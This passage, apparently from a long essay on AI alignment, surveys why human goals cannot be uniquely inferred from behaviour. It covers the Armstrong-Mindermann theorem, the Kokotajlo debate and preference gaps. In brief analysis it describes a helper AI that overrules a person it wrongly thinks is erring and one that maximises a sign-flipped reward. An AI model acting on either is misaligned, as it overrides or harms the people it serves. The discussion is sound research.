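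When outcomes depend on chance, choices reveal even less about rewards. If a man's bus is late half the time, his decision to take it reveals only the average of his rewards for a punctual bus and a late one. Rewards of 4 and 0 average 2, and so do 10 and −6. Once the bus is always late, the helper needs to know whether a late bus is worth 0 or −6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's result in this way, the learned function can take any values wherever the odds have changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by varying the odds. But even a full list of someone's preferences between lotteries over whole histories would leave the scale and some shaping undetermined, just as *a* and *b* are undetermined in *au* + *b*.

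### Beliefs and desires

The woman may also climb the hill because she wrongly thinks the street is closed. Romeo's choice raised the same question about Juliet, and observing more choices doesn't answer it. In a problem with ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities contain only 20 independent numbers, while the reward function has 30 and a table of where she believes each action leads has 300.

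Researchers get round this by making assumptions about either the beliefs or the desires. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real odds. On that assumption, Romeo knew that Juliet was alive. Researchers studying professional tennis players instead assumed that each server wanted to win the game, and used the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

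Knowing what an agent wants is not always enough to infer what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI system that picks one of two treatments, A or B, to give patients the best chance of a good result. The system correctly predicts how each treatment works on ordinary patients. Its developers now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree about ordinary patients but differ about the new ones. Under the first set, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, so the system would pick B. Under the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it would pick A. The system's aim and the behaviour an observer has seen are the same in both cases.

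### Aims that shift with time

A standard reward function also assumes that a person's aims are stable. Under exponential discounting, each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ. This is the only form of discounting under which she never changes her mind about a plan merely because time has passed. Much experimental evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, for example by giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*).

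Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it is better than going home. Once she has the membership, what remains of the plan is worth

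−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. If she is resolute, she sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. If she is naive, she buys it and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she won't exercise and doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward function, and with exponential discounting all three would behave alike.

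The helper might want to know what she would do if she discounted consistently, since many people would call her wasted membership a mistake. Even if the helper knows which type she is and exactly how she discounts, the reward function stays too uncertain to answer this. In almost any problem of limited length, Skalse and Abate prove, for every reward function there is another that predicts the same behaviour from her but has a different best policy under consistent, exponential discounting. The exception is when both ways of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

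The reason is similar to shaping. If she weights the next step by ½, adding 1 to a reward now and subtracting 2 from the next one changes nothing for her. For someone who weights the next step by 0.9, the same change makes the plan worse by 0.8. So a helper can't use her actual choices to work out what she wants and then correct for her impatience, unless other evidence determines the rewards. Methods that build specific biases into the model have to supply that evidence too.

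### How common these assumptions are

Of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 87% relied on utility maximisation, which gives a rough idea of how widely the field shares these assumptions. The figure is partly a result of how the papers were chosen. The reviewers collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited their four starting papers, which included Christiano and colleagues' work on comparing clips. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Researchers who infer values in other ways had little reason to cite the four starting papers, so their work was less likely to be included.

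Two of the reviewers read each paper, and they often disagreed. The reviewers report about 85% agreement overall, but agreement on the fifteen questions in their table averages about 70%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.22 for whether a paper defined values, 0.47 for whether it used preferences or principles, and 0.37 for whether it used utility maximisation. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every paper gets the same answer. Two people who each said "yes" to 87% of papers at random would agree 77% of the time, so the reviewers' 84% agreement on utility maximisation isn't much better than chance. The reviewers also counted 53% of papers as treating values as static, but agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

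The 87% figure is still probably right, because learning from human feedback has reward maximisation built in. But the figure is about how researchers train machines, not what they believe about people. A developer can train a chatbot to maximise a learned reward without thinking that the raters maximise anything. If she learned that reward with the Boltzmann formula, however, she has treated their ratings as noisy measurements of a single number for each reply.

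## Why is goal inference hard even when every choice is known?

The Boltzmann formula is an error model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve her aims. Researchers pick it before seeing any of her choices, and a different error model would lead them to infer different rewards from the same choices. With enough data, a machine might learn the right error model along with her aims. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what a helper could do with unlimited data.

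### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano imagines a helper with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer any question. The helper can look up how she would describe her wishes today, after a week's thought, or after reading every book in the library. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

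He calls this the easy goal inference problem because a real helper sees only a few of a person's choices and has limited computing power. The problem also doesn't require a utility function as the answer. A ranking with gaps, a set of utility functions, or a list of values with the reasons behind them is enough, and none of these has to be exact. Rohin Shah, who republished the essay in a series on learning human values, makes the same point in his introduction to it.

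Christiano nevertheless thinks the problem is wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world. Suppose a novelist picks up her phone every ten minutes while she writes. Machine-learning researchers usually prefer the more accurate model, but the most accurate model of her is the full table of her choices, and a helper that followed that table to write in her place would also stop every ten minutes.

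To write better than she does, the helper has to depart from the table in some places, and the error model determines which ones. The helper should omit the phone if she wants to finish the book and gets distracted, but keep it if she likes to alternate between writing and chatting. The table includes her complaints about the phone, but she may complain because she likes to seem hard-working. Both accounts can fit every entry in the table, so they predict her choices equally well. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

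Most error models in use treat mistakes as random. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah explains that this fails when somebody makes the same mistake every time. Under the Boltzmann model, repeating a mistake that consistently by chance would be as unlikely as a coin landing tails on every toss, so the model infers that the person wanted to act that way. In the novelist's case, it would assign a high reward to the phone.

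A more realistic error model would have to list people's systematic flaws, and Christiano doubts that this is easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He isn't sure there is a good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. The most likely principled answer to what a person's brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what she is trying to achieve when she writes a novel. Cognitive scientists might solve the problem, but he thinks they are more likely to discover that the question was badly defined.

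Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains. Drivers behave almost rationally, and a simple error model is roughly right for them, which fits the success of the route-finding methods in the previous section. A driver's destination is also usually obvious, so a wrong turn is easy to recognise. Christiano expects the simple approach to fail for designing cities, running companies and setting policy. A city planner who approves a motorway through an old neighbourhood may have underestimated the damage, or she may care more about commuters than about residents, and there is no agreed goal to check her decision against.

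Desires that affect a person's behaviour are hard to find, and even a complete table could leave out others. If she has a desire that she would never act on or mention in any circumstances, no entry in the table depends on it.

### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized part of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person's world as a set of states, each with a choice of actions. The person's policy π picks one action in every state, and a reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the model covers people whose choices depend on the past.

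The planner, *p*, is the procedure, including all its flaws, that turns her aims into behaviour. Mathematically, it takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with her if *p*(R) = π, which means someone with that planner and those rewards would do exactly what she does. The helper knows π completely and wants to find R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(R) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing what an agent would choose in every situation does not rule out any reward function.

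Suppose a man abstains from cigarettes when he is alone and smokes when he is with friends. With these two states and two actions, at least five pairs are compatible with his policy. In each reward cell below, the first number is for abstaining and the second is for smoking.

| Pair | Rewards alone | Rewards with friends | Planner | Where he errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the best action when alone, copies his friends in company | With friends |
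| Sensible, signs flipped | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the worst action when alone, copies his friends in company | Alone |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Abstains alone and smokes with friends, whatever the rewards | Nowhere |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Nowhere |
| Greedy, signs flipped | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Everywhere |

If a man smokes with friends but not when alone, the sensible reading is that he wants to quit and gives in to his friends. Flipping the signs of both his planner and his reward function gives another reading, in which he wants to smoke but perversely does the opposite whenever he is alone. In general, the flipped planner −*p* maps each reward function to the behavior that *p* would produce for its negative, so (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R), and both readings predict the same choices.

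Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because they contain a copy of the policy but give no insight into it. In the indifferent pair the planner contains the copy, and in the greedy pair the reward function does, since it is the 1-and-0 function. In the pair with the signs flipped, he wants the opposite of everything he does.

If we apply the greedy pair to his whole life, it implies that he wanted to make all his typing errors and miss all the buses he missed. The pair seems quite reasonable with only two states because many people do like to smoke only in company.

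A helper would treat him differently under each pair. It would help him refuse a cigarette at parties, bring him one when he is alone, do anything at all, leave him as he is, or try to reverse everything he does.

The table of his behaviour doesn't even make some reward functions likelier than others, unless the helper already knows something about planners. Suppose rewards can only be 0 or 1. The four cells then allow 16 reward functions. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the man's policy. If the helper starts out thinking that all planners are equally likely, then

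P(π | R) = ¼ for every R

and observing everything he would ever do leaves its opinion of his rewards where it started.

The ambiguity about the woman on the hill was different because the helper knew her planner, so changing the map could reveal which rewards were right. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards up to an added constant. But when the planner is unknown, more environments don't help, because the complete table of choices already covers all of them and every compatible pair of planner and rewards agrees with it.

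A modest assumption about the planner doesn't help much either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person learns from experience, so that her average shortfall from the best she could do shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour then reveals nothing about her rewards beyond which action she prefers in each state. The stronger Boltzmann assumption allows an estimate of the rewards, but to fit it perfectly she would have to know exactly how good each of her options is.

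Shah and three colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a neural network to learn a planner and a reward function together from simulated human behaviour. Without further assumptions, the network found a combination that reproduced the behaviour, but the reward function was more or less arbitrary. Shah told Filan that a machine that maximised this function earned about zero true reward on average, as one would expect from a random reward function.

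Knowing how an agent works inside doesn't always help us infer its goals. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then press a second button. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch coerces it, as brain surgery might. It may always have preferred the second, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change its tastes.

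The inner workings of a more complicated agent can help reveal its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand and stays in. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when those chances are good, she seems to want the money. If it stays in because Bob's confidence suggests that he will probably win, she seems to want to lose. But this works only if someone can tell which part of the program estimates who will win, and while that part may be labelled in a computer program, the parts of a brain have no labels.

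### What a wrong guess can cost

When a helper can't identify the right reward function, even a cautious plan meant to do fairly well under all the candidates can't guarantee much. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine that observes its own rewards through a faulty sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the result to a helper that observes a person's aims through a faulty planner.

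The measure is regret, the difference between the reward that the best plan would have earned and the reward that the helper's plan earns. Suppose a helper acts for ten days and the person's reward each day lies between 0 and 1. Under reward function R, the best plan earns 9 in total and the worst earns 1. Now consider the mirror image, 1 − R. A plan that earns G under R earns 10 − G under the mirror image, where the best plan also earns 9. The helper's regret is therefore

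9 − G under R, and 9 − (10 − G) = G − 1 under its mirror image

These add up to 8 whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is 4 or more. In general, if every reward function remains possible, then for any plan π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the left side takes the worst reward function for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of any plan π′ and any reward function.

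The factor of a half applies to a helper that hedges. A helper that picks R and maximises it earns 9 if R is right, but if the mirror image is right, it earns 1 and its regret is the full 8. Armstrong and Mindermann's warning that regret could be nearly maximal therefore applies to a helper that doesn't hedge.

The bound is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a helper will usually do badly. It also adds little to the earlier work. In a published review for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the regret theorem was essentially Everitt and colleagues' own. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

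### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Many impossibility results of this kind lose their force under Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations over complicated ones. Someone who has seen the sun rise every day can't logically rule out the theory that it will rise until next Tuesday and then stop, but she can reject that theory as needlessly complicated. Occam's razor might seem to rule out, in the same way, the theory that a smoker wants the opposite of everything he does.

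Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy after one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. The policy yields each degenerate pair after a few more short instructions. For the greedy pair, the reward function is the 1-and-0 function, which runs the policy to check each action, and the planner picks the highest number.

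Suppose that the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and that each step adds a hundred. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. If *c* stands for the small allowance, and D is any of the three degenerate pairs,

K(D) ≤ K(*p*, R) + *c*

for every compatible pair (*p*, R), including the sensible one. Flipping both signs is also a short instruction, so the complexities of (*p*, R) and (−*p*, −R) differ by at most *c*.

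Both results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair would take millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language that can express the basic instructions briefly, as ordinary languages can.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting only the reward function's complexity favours a reward of zero, and counting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixed pair can still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

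A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the greedy planner, because it has to run the policy once for every available action, whereas the indifferent planner runs it only once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pairs can also avoid this penalty if the planner may read the code of its reward function. Shah notes that the main proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and regards it as only suggestive evidence about the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models.

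### What the proof leaves out

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close in complexity to the simplest pair, but not that applying Occam's razor would lead to one of them. Even a small difference in complexity may matter, because a standard way of applying the razor halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest, at a million bits, and a degenerate pair took 1,000,200 bits, the sensible pair would start out 2²⁰⁰ times as probable.

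The paper's conclusion therefore needs a further claim, that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it informally. A sensible pair has to describe a person's biases in great numerical detail. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, for example, it would have to determine exactly how far the digits of each student's social security number shifted the price of each product. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they imply that people never err or always err.

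They also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explain the same behaviour differently, some people think the Allais choices are rational and others don't, and the order of questions can change how someone describes their values. A particular sensible pair would have to include answers to all these questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's aims from their behaviour and have not found one.

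The NeurIPS reviewer who praised the argument about simplicity called an assumption behind this step strong and unjustified. The reviewer also noted that *c* might be large, which would make a vast number of pairs count as close to the simplest. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that the assumption was plausible, but it remains unproved. Later researchers have tended to treat the matter as settled. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for instance, cites the paper as showing that a bias towards simplicity can't in general recover an agent's true preferences.

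### Could the sensible pair be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. Each degenerate pair contains a program for the policy, and the shortest such program might work by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. Each degenerate pair would then consist of the sensible pair plus some extra code, so a search that tried the shortest programs first would find the sensible pair first.

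He argued that the conjecture's supporters had not ruled this out. A sensible pair and human behaviour are both complicated, and only their relative complexity matters. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, such as which choices are mistakes, but extra information doesn't have to make a program longer. For example, the instruction "print the first thousand even numbers" contains a rule for continuing the list, which the printed list lacks, yet the instruction is much shorter than the list.

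Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed image files. One file unpacks into a single picture, which stands for the policy. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one, which stands for a map of the person's mistakes. The second file must be larger unless the second picture follows from the first in some simple way. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy is the sensible pair, the map of mistakes requires no extra information. Armstrong conceded that this was possible but said that it needed support. He added that the failure so far to find a simple way to get from the policy to the mistakes was evidence against it.

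That evidence is weak because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of a program, not on how long it takes to run. The instruction "Find the shortest program that generates this behaviour and separate its two parts" is short, but nobody could carry it out, so centuries of failure reveal little about whether it would give a sensible answer.

Disagreements between people are better evidence, though they don't settle the question. If two observers disagree about which of the smoker's choices are mistakes, at least one of their accounts isn't the simplest and needs extra bits. But Christiano asked for *any* reasonable answer, so it would be enough if one reasonable account were the simplest.

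Kokotajlo raised his hypothesis to point out a gap in the argument, but he doubts that it is true. He expects better theories of the brain to explain behaviour in terms of many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct. This seems the most likely outcome. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might simulate a growing brain, and no line of that program would have to correspond to the person's aims.

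### Physics and the flipped signs

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much, because it seems to work equally well against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation has degenerate solutions too. The laws might produce E whatever the initial conditions are, or the initial conditions might already contain all of E while the laws do nothing. Both solutions are only slightly more complex than the simplest one, yet most people think we can use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics.

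Armstrong mainly replied that physicists want to predict what happens, which doesn't require the right division into parts. He compared this with finding a person's policy, which enough observation could also reveal. Kokotajlo answered that physicists do need the right division, because they also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. For example, they might ask whether anyone would have launched a missile if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Laws that produce the same history from any starting point imply that posting the codes would have changed nothing.

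A commenter on the exchange found a better difference, which is that the laws of physics apply repeatedly to different conditions, while a person's planner has only ever worked on one reward function, that person's own. A ball dropped today and a ball dropped tomorrow both test the same law, and a short law that covers both is simpler than a list of what each ball did. To test a theory of the smoker's planner in the same way, a helper would have to see what he would do if he had different aims and the same flaws. The table lists what he would do in every situation, but only with the aims he already has.

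The flipped signs also matter for helping a person, though not for predicting what they will do. Armstrong took them as proof that Occam's razor can't work on people, since a pair of planner and reward function is almost exactly as simple as its negative. Kokotajlo replied that a twist that cancels itself out can be added to any theory in any field, and nobody thinks this refutes the razor. He is right about prediction, since a physicist whose theory contained two cancelling minus signs would still predict every experiment correctly. But a helper takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it with its own planner. If that reward function has a flipped sign, nothing cancels it any more, and the helper works to make the person's life worse.

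Occam's razor could still favour the sensible pair, because the flipped pair's two minus signs add a few bits to its description. But that depends on the language used for the description. If "take the lowest number" is a shorter instruction than "take the highest", as it might be in software written for minimisation, the flipped pair could be the simpler one. It would be reckless to let the choice of language determine whether we help or harm somebody.

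*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes the same symmetry in its measure of how strongly a policy pursues a given utility function. On this measure, a mouse that always avoids cheese can be as goal-directed towards cheese as one that always finds it. The paper suggests giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This works because the researcher already knows which utility function to test. A helper doesn't know which one the smoker has, and the smoker who does worse than chance on one reward function does better than chance on its negative.

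### Ruling out the absurd cases

One commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested a way to exclude the absurd pairs by hand. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was reason enough to reject any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. He thought a few more tests of this kind might leave mostly harmless reward functions.

Armstrong agrees that the standard degenerate pairs are easy to exclude. The rule that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational excludes all three. The rule that a particular apparent preference is genuine excludes the sensible pair with its signs flipped. But many slightly less degenerate pairs remain. One might match the sensible pair in the kitchen and copy the policy everywhere else. He thinks anyone who kept adding rules to exclude them would end up writing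 the sensible reward function by hand. The commenter was not convinced, and neither of them could show how many rules it would take.

More sophisticated uses of simplicity also rely on an extra rule. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a proposal by Kosoy to look for a utility function that is much simpler than any policy that scores at least as well on it. A reward of zero fails this test because every policy maximises it, including very simple ones such as "always abstain". The policy-copying reward fails because it is about as complex as the policy. The test picks out aims that a person achieves impressively well. This is reasonable, but it assumes that she is good at getting what she wants, and the smoker may not be.

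Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because it determines what counts as an aim or a mistake, and observing her behaviour cannot establish it. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what a person wants seems to be a fact about her mind. But it fits the helper's situation, because deciding which of her habits to correct involves deciding how she ought to behave.

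Giving a machine a library of psychology wouldn't remove the need for these assumptions. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that the machine can treat everything people write about their aims as more behaviour to predict, much as a voter may treat a dishonest politician's speech as something said to win votes. The machine can learn that people write "anchoring is a bias" without having reason to believe that anchoring is one. He adds that the theorem doesn't justify radical scepticism about other minds. People do infer one another's aims and often agree about them. He and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions so familiar that the inference feels easy.

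These shared assumptions are sometimes not enough to identify a person's goals. Kokotajlo imagines a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, and mostly where others can see. He may care and have a long list of excuses for not giving more, or he may only want his friends to think he cares, which is a much shorter explanation. A helper who believes the first account will remind him to give more, while one who believes the second will help him be seen giving. If both accounts fit everything he would ever do or say, a helper who chooses the second because it is shorter is assuming that the simplest account of a man's motives is the true one. His friends might disagree, and the table can't show which of them is right.

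## Does the difficulty go away if utility functions are given up?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem only for reward functions, which give each action a number, but a short extension of the proof covers other representations of values too. The theorem is therefore also a problem for people who doubt that human values fit on a numerical scale. Christiano didn't expect giving up such scales to remove the difficulty, since he asked for any reasonable representation of what a person wants, but he didn't prove that the representation makes no difference.

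### Replacing the reward function

Let V be any collection of descriptions of what a person might value. It could contain rankings with gaps, sets of utility functions, or written accounts of her values and the reasons behind them. A planner is now any procedure that takes a description from V and returns a policy. For any description v and any policy π, there is a planner *p* with *p*(v) = π, namely the one that returns π whatever description it receives. The original proof uses the same planner and does not depend on rewards being numbers.

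The man who abstains from cigarettes when alone and smokes with friends can be described by how he ranks abstaining and smoking in each situation, instead of by rewards. If his rankings must be complete, then in each situation he prefers abstaining, prefers smoking or is indifferent, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible descriptions. If gaps are allowed, he may also have no ranking of the two, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. Either way, exactly a quarter of the possible planners turn any given description into his actual policy, as with rewards. A helper that starts out thinking all planners equally likely therefore still learns nothing about his rankings from watching him.

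The argument about simplicity also carries over, as long as V contains at least one short description. We can pair that description with the planner that ignores it. This pair is barely longer than a program for the policy, so it is again close to the simplest possible pair.

Another absurd pair, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does, is easier to exclude. It requires a description of what she wants that can copy her whole policy. A ranking of histories can do that, but a list of thick values may not be able to if Edelman and colleagues succeed in restricting the form a value can take. This restriction would not exclude the planner that ignores its input.

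A defender of thick values can object that these values limit which planners are possible, because "honest" describes behaviour as well as praising it. If a woman lies whenever it suits her, never regrets it and never minds when others lie, it seems absurd to say that she values honesty. I think this objection succeeds in extreme cases, because the meaning of the word rules out some combinations of values and behaviour. But the limit is a normative assumption about what counts as having a value, and we could add a similar one to utility theory by refusing to say that someone wants money if she never takes any. The limit also leaves ordinary disputes open. A man who praises honesty but often lies to spare people's feelings may be weak-willed, or he may put kindness first.

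### Turning values upside down

Changing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour the same, and rankings with gaps have the same symmetry. Reversing a ranking swaps the two options in every strict preference and leaves ties and gaps unchanged. The would-be lawyer then prefers law at $80,000 to law at $85,000, and still can't rank the clarinet against either. The reversed ranking is transitive if the original is, and reversing it again restores the original.

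A ranking v has a reverse, v*, and a planner p has a counterpart, p*, that reverses the ranking it receives before applying p. Then p*(v*) = p(v), so someone who has the reversed ranking and also reads it backwards behaves exactly like a sensible person with ranking v. A set of utility functions can also be reversed, by changing the sign of every function in it.

Gaps in her ranking do limit the damage. A helper that has the ranking backwards will push her towards the lower salary, but it has no reason to push her from law into music or back, because reversing a ranking doesn't create a preference between options it leaves unranked.

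It is less clear that thick values can be reversed. Suppose someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. The reverse might be that she values deceit because it destroys trust, that she values deceit although it destroys trust, or that she avoids honesty because she wants to prevent trust. These describe different people, and no rule as short as "add a minus sign" picks one of them. If the reversed description has to be much longer than the original, we can use Occam's razor to reject it, which would be an advantage over numerical utilities.

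The advantage may not last, because a helper has to turn a person's values into at least some judgements about which options are better. Changing one word turns "she counts an option's honesty for it" into "she counts an option's honesty against it", and the second description also fits an honest woman's behaviour perfectly if we assume that her planner always picks the option she considers worst. We could forbid such descriptions because "honesty" is a term of praise, but some cynics do think honesty is for fools, and a helper needs a way to describe them.

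### What gaps explain away

Rejecting utility functions also has a drawback. Suppose a person makes a mistake only when she picks one option while preferring another that was available. An empty ranking, which places no option above, below or equal to any other, is then compatible with everything she could do and never implies that she made a mistake.

The person with the empty ranking, who has no preferences between the options, is the extreme case in a model from *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026). The model orders the options from best to worst and sorts people by how far apart two options must be before they can tell which is better. With five jobs, a person who can distinguish neighbours always takes the best job. One who can only distinguish jobs at least two places apart takes either of the top two, and one with the empty ranking takes any of the five. Her behaviour is recognisable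 because people in this model choose at random when they have no preference. The empty ranking alone doesn't require random choice, since someone with no preferences could also take the same job every time.

Utility theory has a similar loophole, since a person who is indifferent between all options can't make a mistake either. But a single known preference narrows that loophole much more than it narrows the one created by gaps. If the would-be lawyer prefers law at $85,000 to law at $80,000, and her ranking is complete, she can be indifferent between the clarinet and at most one of the law jobs. If her ranking can have gaps, she may be unable to rank the clarinet against either job. A helper could therefore accept the few preferences that nobody doubts and explain all her other choices as choices between options she can't rank.

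The table gives the number of rankings of these three jobs under which none of her choices is a mistake, which shows how much information the helper loses.

| What the helper knows | Complete rankings | Rankings if gaps are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 29 |
| She picks law at $85,000 over law at $80,000, and both over the clarinet | 4 | 13 |
| She picks the clarinet over law at $85,000, law at $85,000 over law at $80,000, and law at $80,000 over the clarinet | 1 | 8 |
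| The same three choices, and she definitely prefers the higher law salary | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a helper that assumes a complete ranking can conclude that she made a mistake, changed her mind, or reacted to how the question was worded. If gaps are allowed, exactly one ranking fits, with a gap between the clarinet and each law job, and it explains her choices without any of these. Cycles are among the few signs of error that a helper could detect from choices alone, and allowing gaps makes them inconclusive.

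*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the same kind of problem when utility functions become less restricted. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that she gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. But if her utility function can depend on the whole sequence of purchases, a version of the 1-and-0 function fits just as well. The paper adds that every way of representing preferences involves this trade-off. A list of comparisons between complete histories of the world could express any preferences, but it would be enormous and give almost no guidance about a new choice. The paper argues for looser representations than utility functions, which makes its acknowledgment of their drawbacks more credible.

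### What forced choices hide

Gaps can also keep a helper from seeing mistakes where there are none. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has two utility functions and no settled way to weigh them. When an experimenter makes her choose, she averages the two functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.

The would-be lawyer's two functions give law at $80,000 scores of 19 and 14, law at $85,000 scores of 20 and 14.5, and the clarinet 15 and 18. Suppose the weight she puts on the first function is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She then picks

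- law at $85,000 over law at $80,000 every time, because both functions agree;
- law at $80,000 over the clarinet when the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time;
- law at $85,000 over the clarinet when the weight is above about 0.41, which is 59% of the time.

A helper that assumes a single utility function with random errors will infer that she is very unreliable about careers, even though she has never picked an option that both of her functions rank lower. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the weight varies only a little, her choices look almost exactly like those of someone with one utility function and random errors, with larger errors where her two functions disagree more.

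They then consider a machine that assists her and has thought of a change to her plans. It can make the change, drop it, or let her decide. If she makes no errors, letting her decide is never worse than deciding for her. If she seems to make errors and the machine is certain what she wants, letting her decide is never the best option. A rational person who is made to choose between options she can't compare can seem to make errors, so the machine may overrule her when she has done nothing wrong. If she can say that she can't compare them, and the machine keeps track of both functions, letting her decide is again never worse. This protects people who only seem to make errors. The machine still has no reason to consult people who really do make them unless it is uncertain about their values.

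The pattern of her choices is also useful evidence. Carelessness would not explain why she wavers between law and music but never between two salaries for the same job. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Ok and Tserenjigmid that repeated choices can distinguish indifference from indecision. It also reports a 2022 experiment in which people who could postpone a choice were more consistent than those who could not. But a helper can only infer a gap in her preferences from wavering if it knows how people choose when they have no preference. Someone who always falls back on the familiar option would not waver.

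People who rate chatbot replies for AI developers usually have to choose one reply over another. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* points out that the recorded choice is the same whether the rater found it clear, felt torn about something important, or thought the difference too small to matter. The paper suggests that these choices may not deserve equal moral authority. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters who compare replies with different strengths tend to judge by whichever feature stands out, and some ratings of routine exchanges reflect no opinion. It recommends adding options such as "unsure" and not penalising raters who use them.

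In a small study, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) had twenty people judge three replies to each prompt separately instead of picking a winner. They accepted 625 of 963 (65%). A rater who accepts two replies may still prefer one of them, so the result doesn't measure gaps in people's preferences. It does show that picking a single winner discards information, since the losing reply was often acceptable too.

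An "unsure" button helps only if the helper knows why a rater pressed it. Her preferences may not rank the options, she may lack information, or she may just want to finish, and the helper should respond differently in each case.

### Economics without utility

Economists ran into the same problem when experiments cast doubt on utility maximisation, because they need to know what people want in order to judge whether a policy makes those people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to solve it without assuming any particular explanation for people's choices. In their theory, x is unambiguously better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

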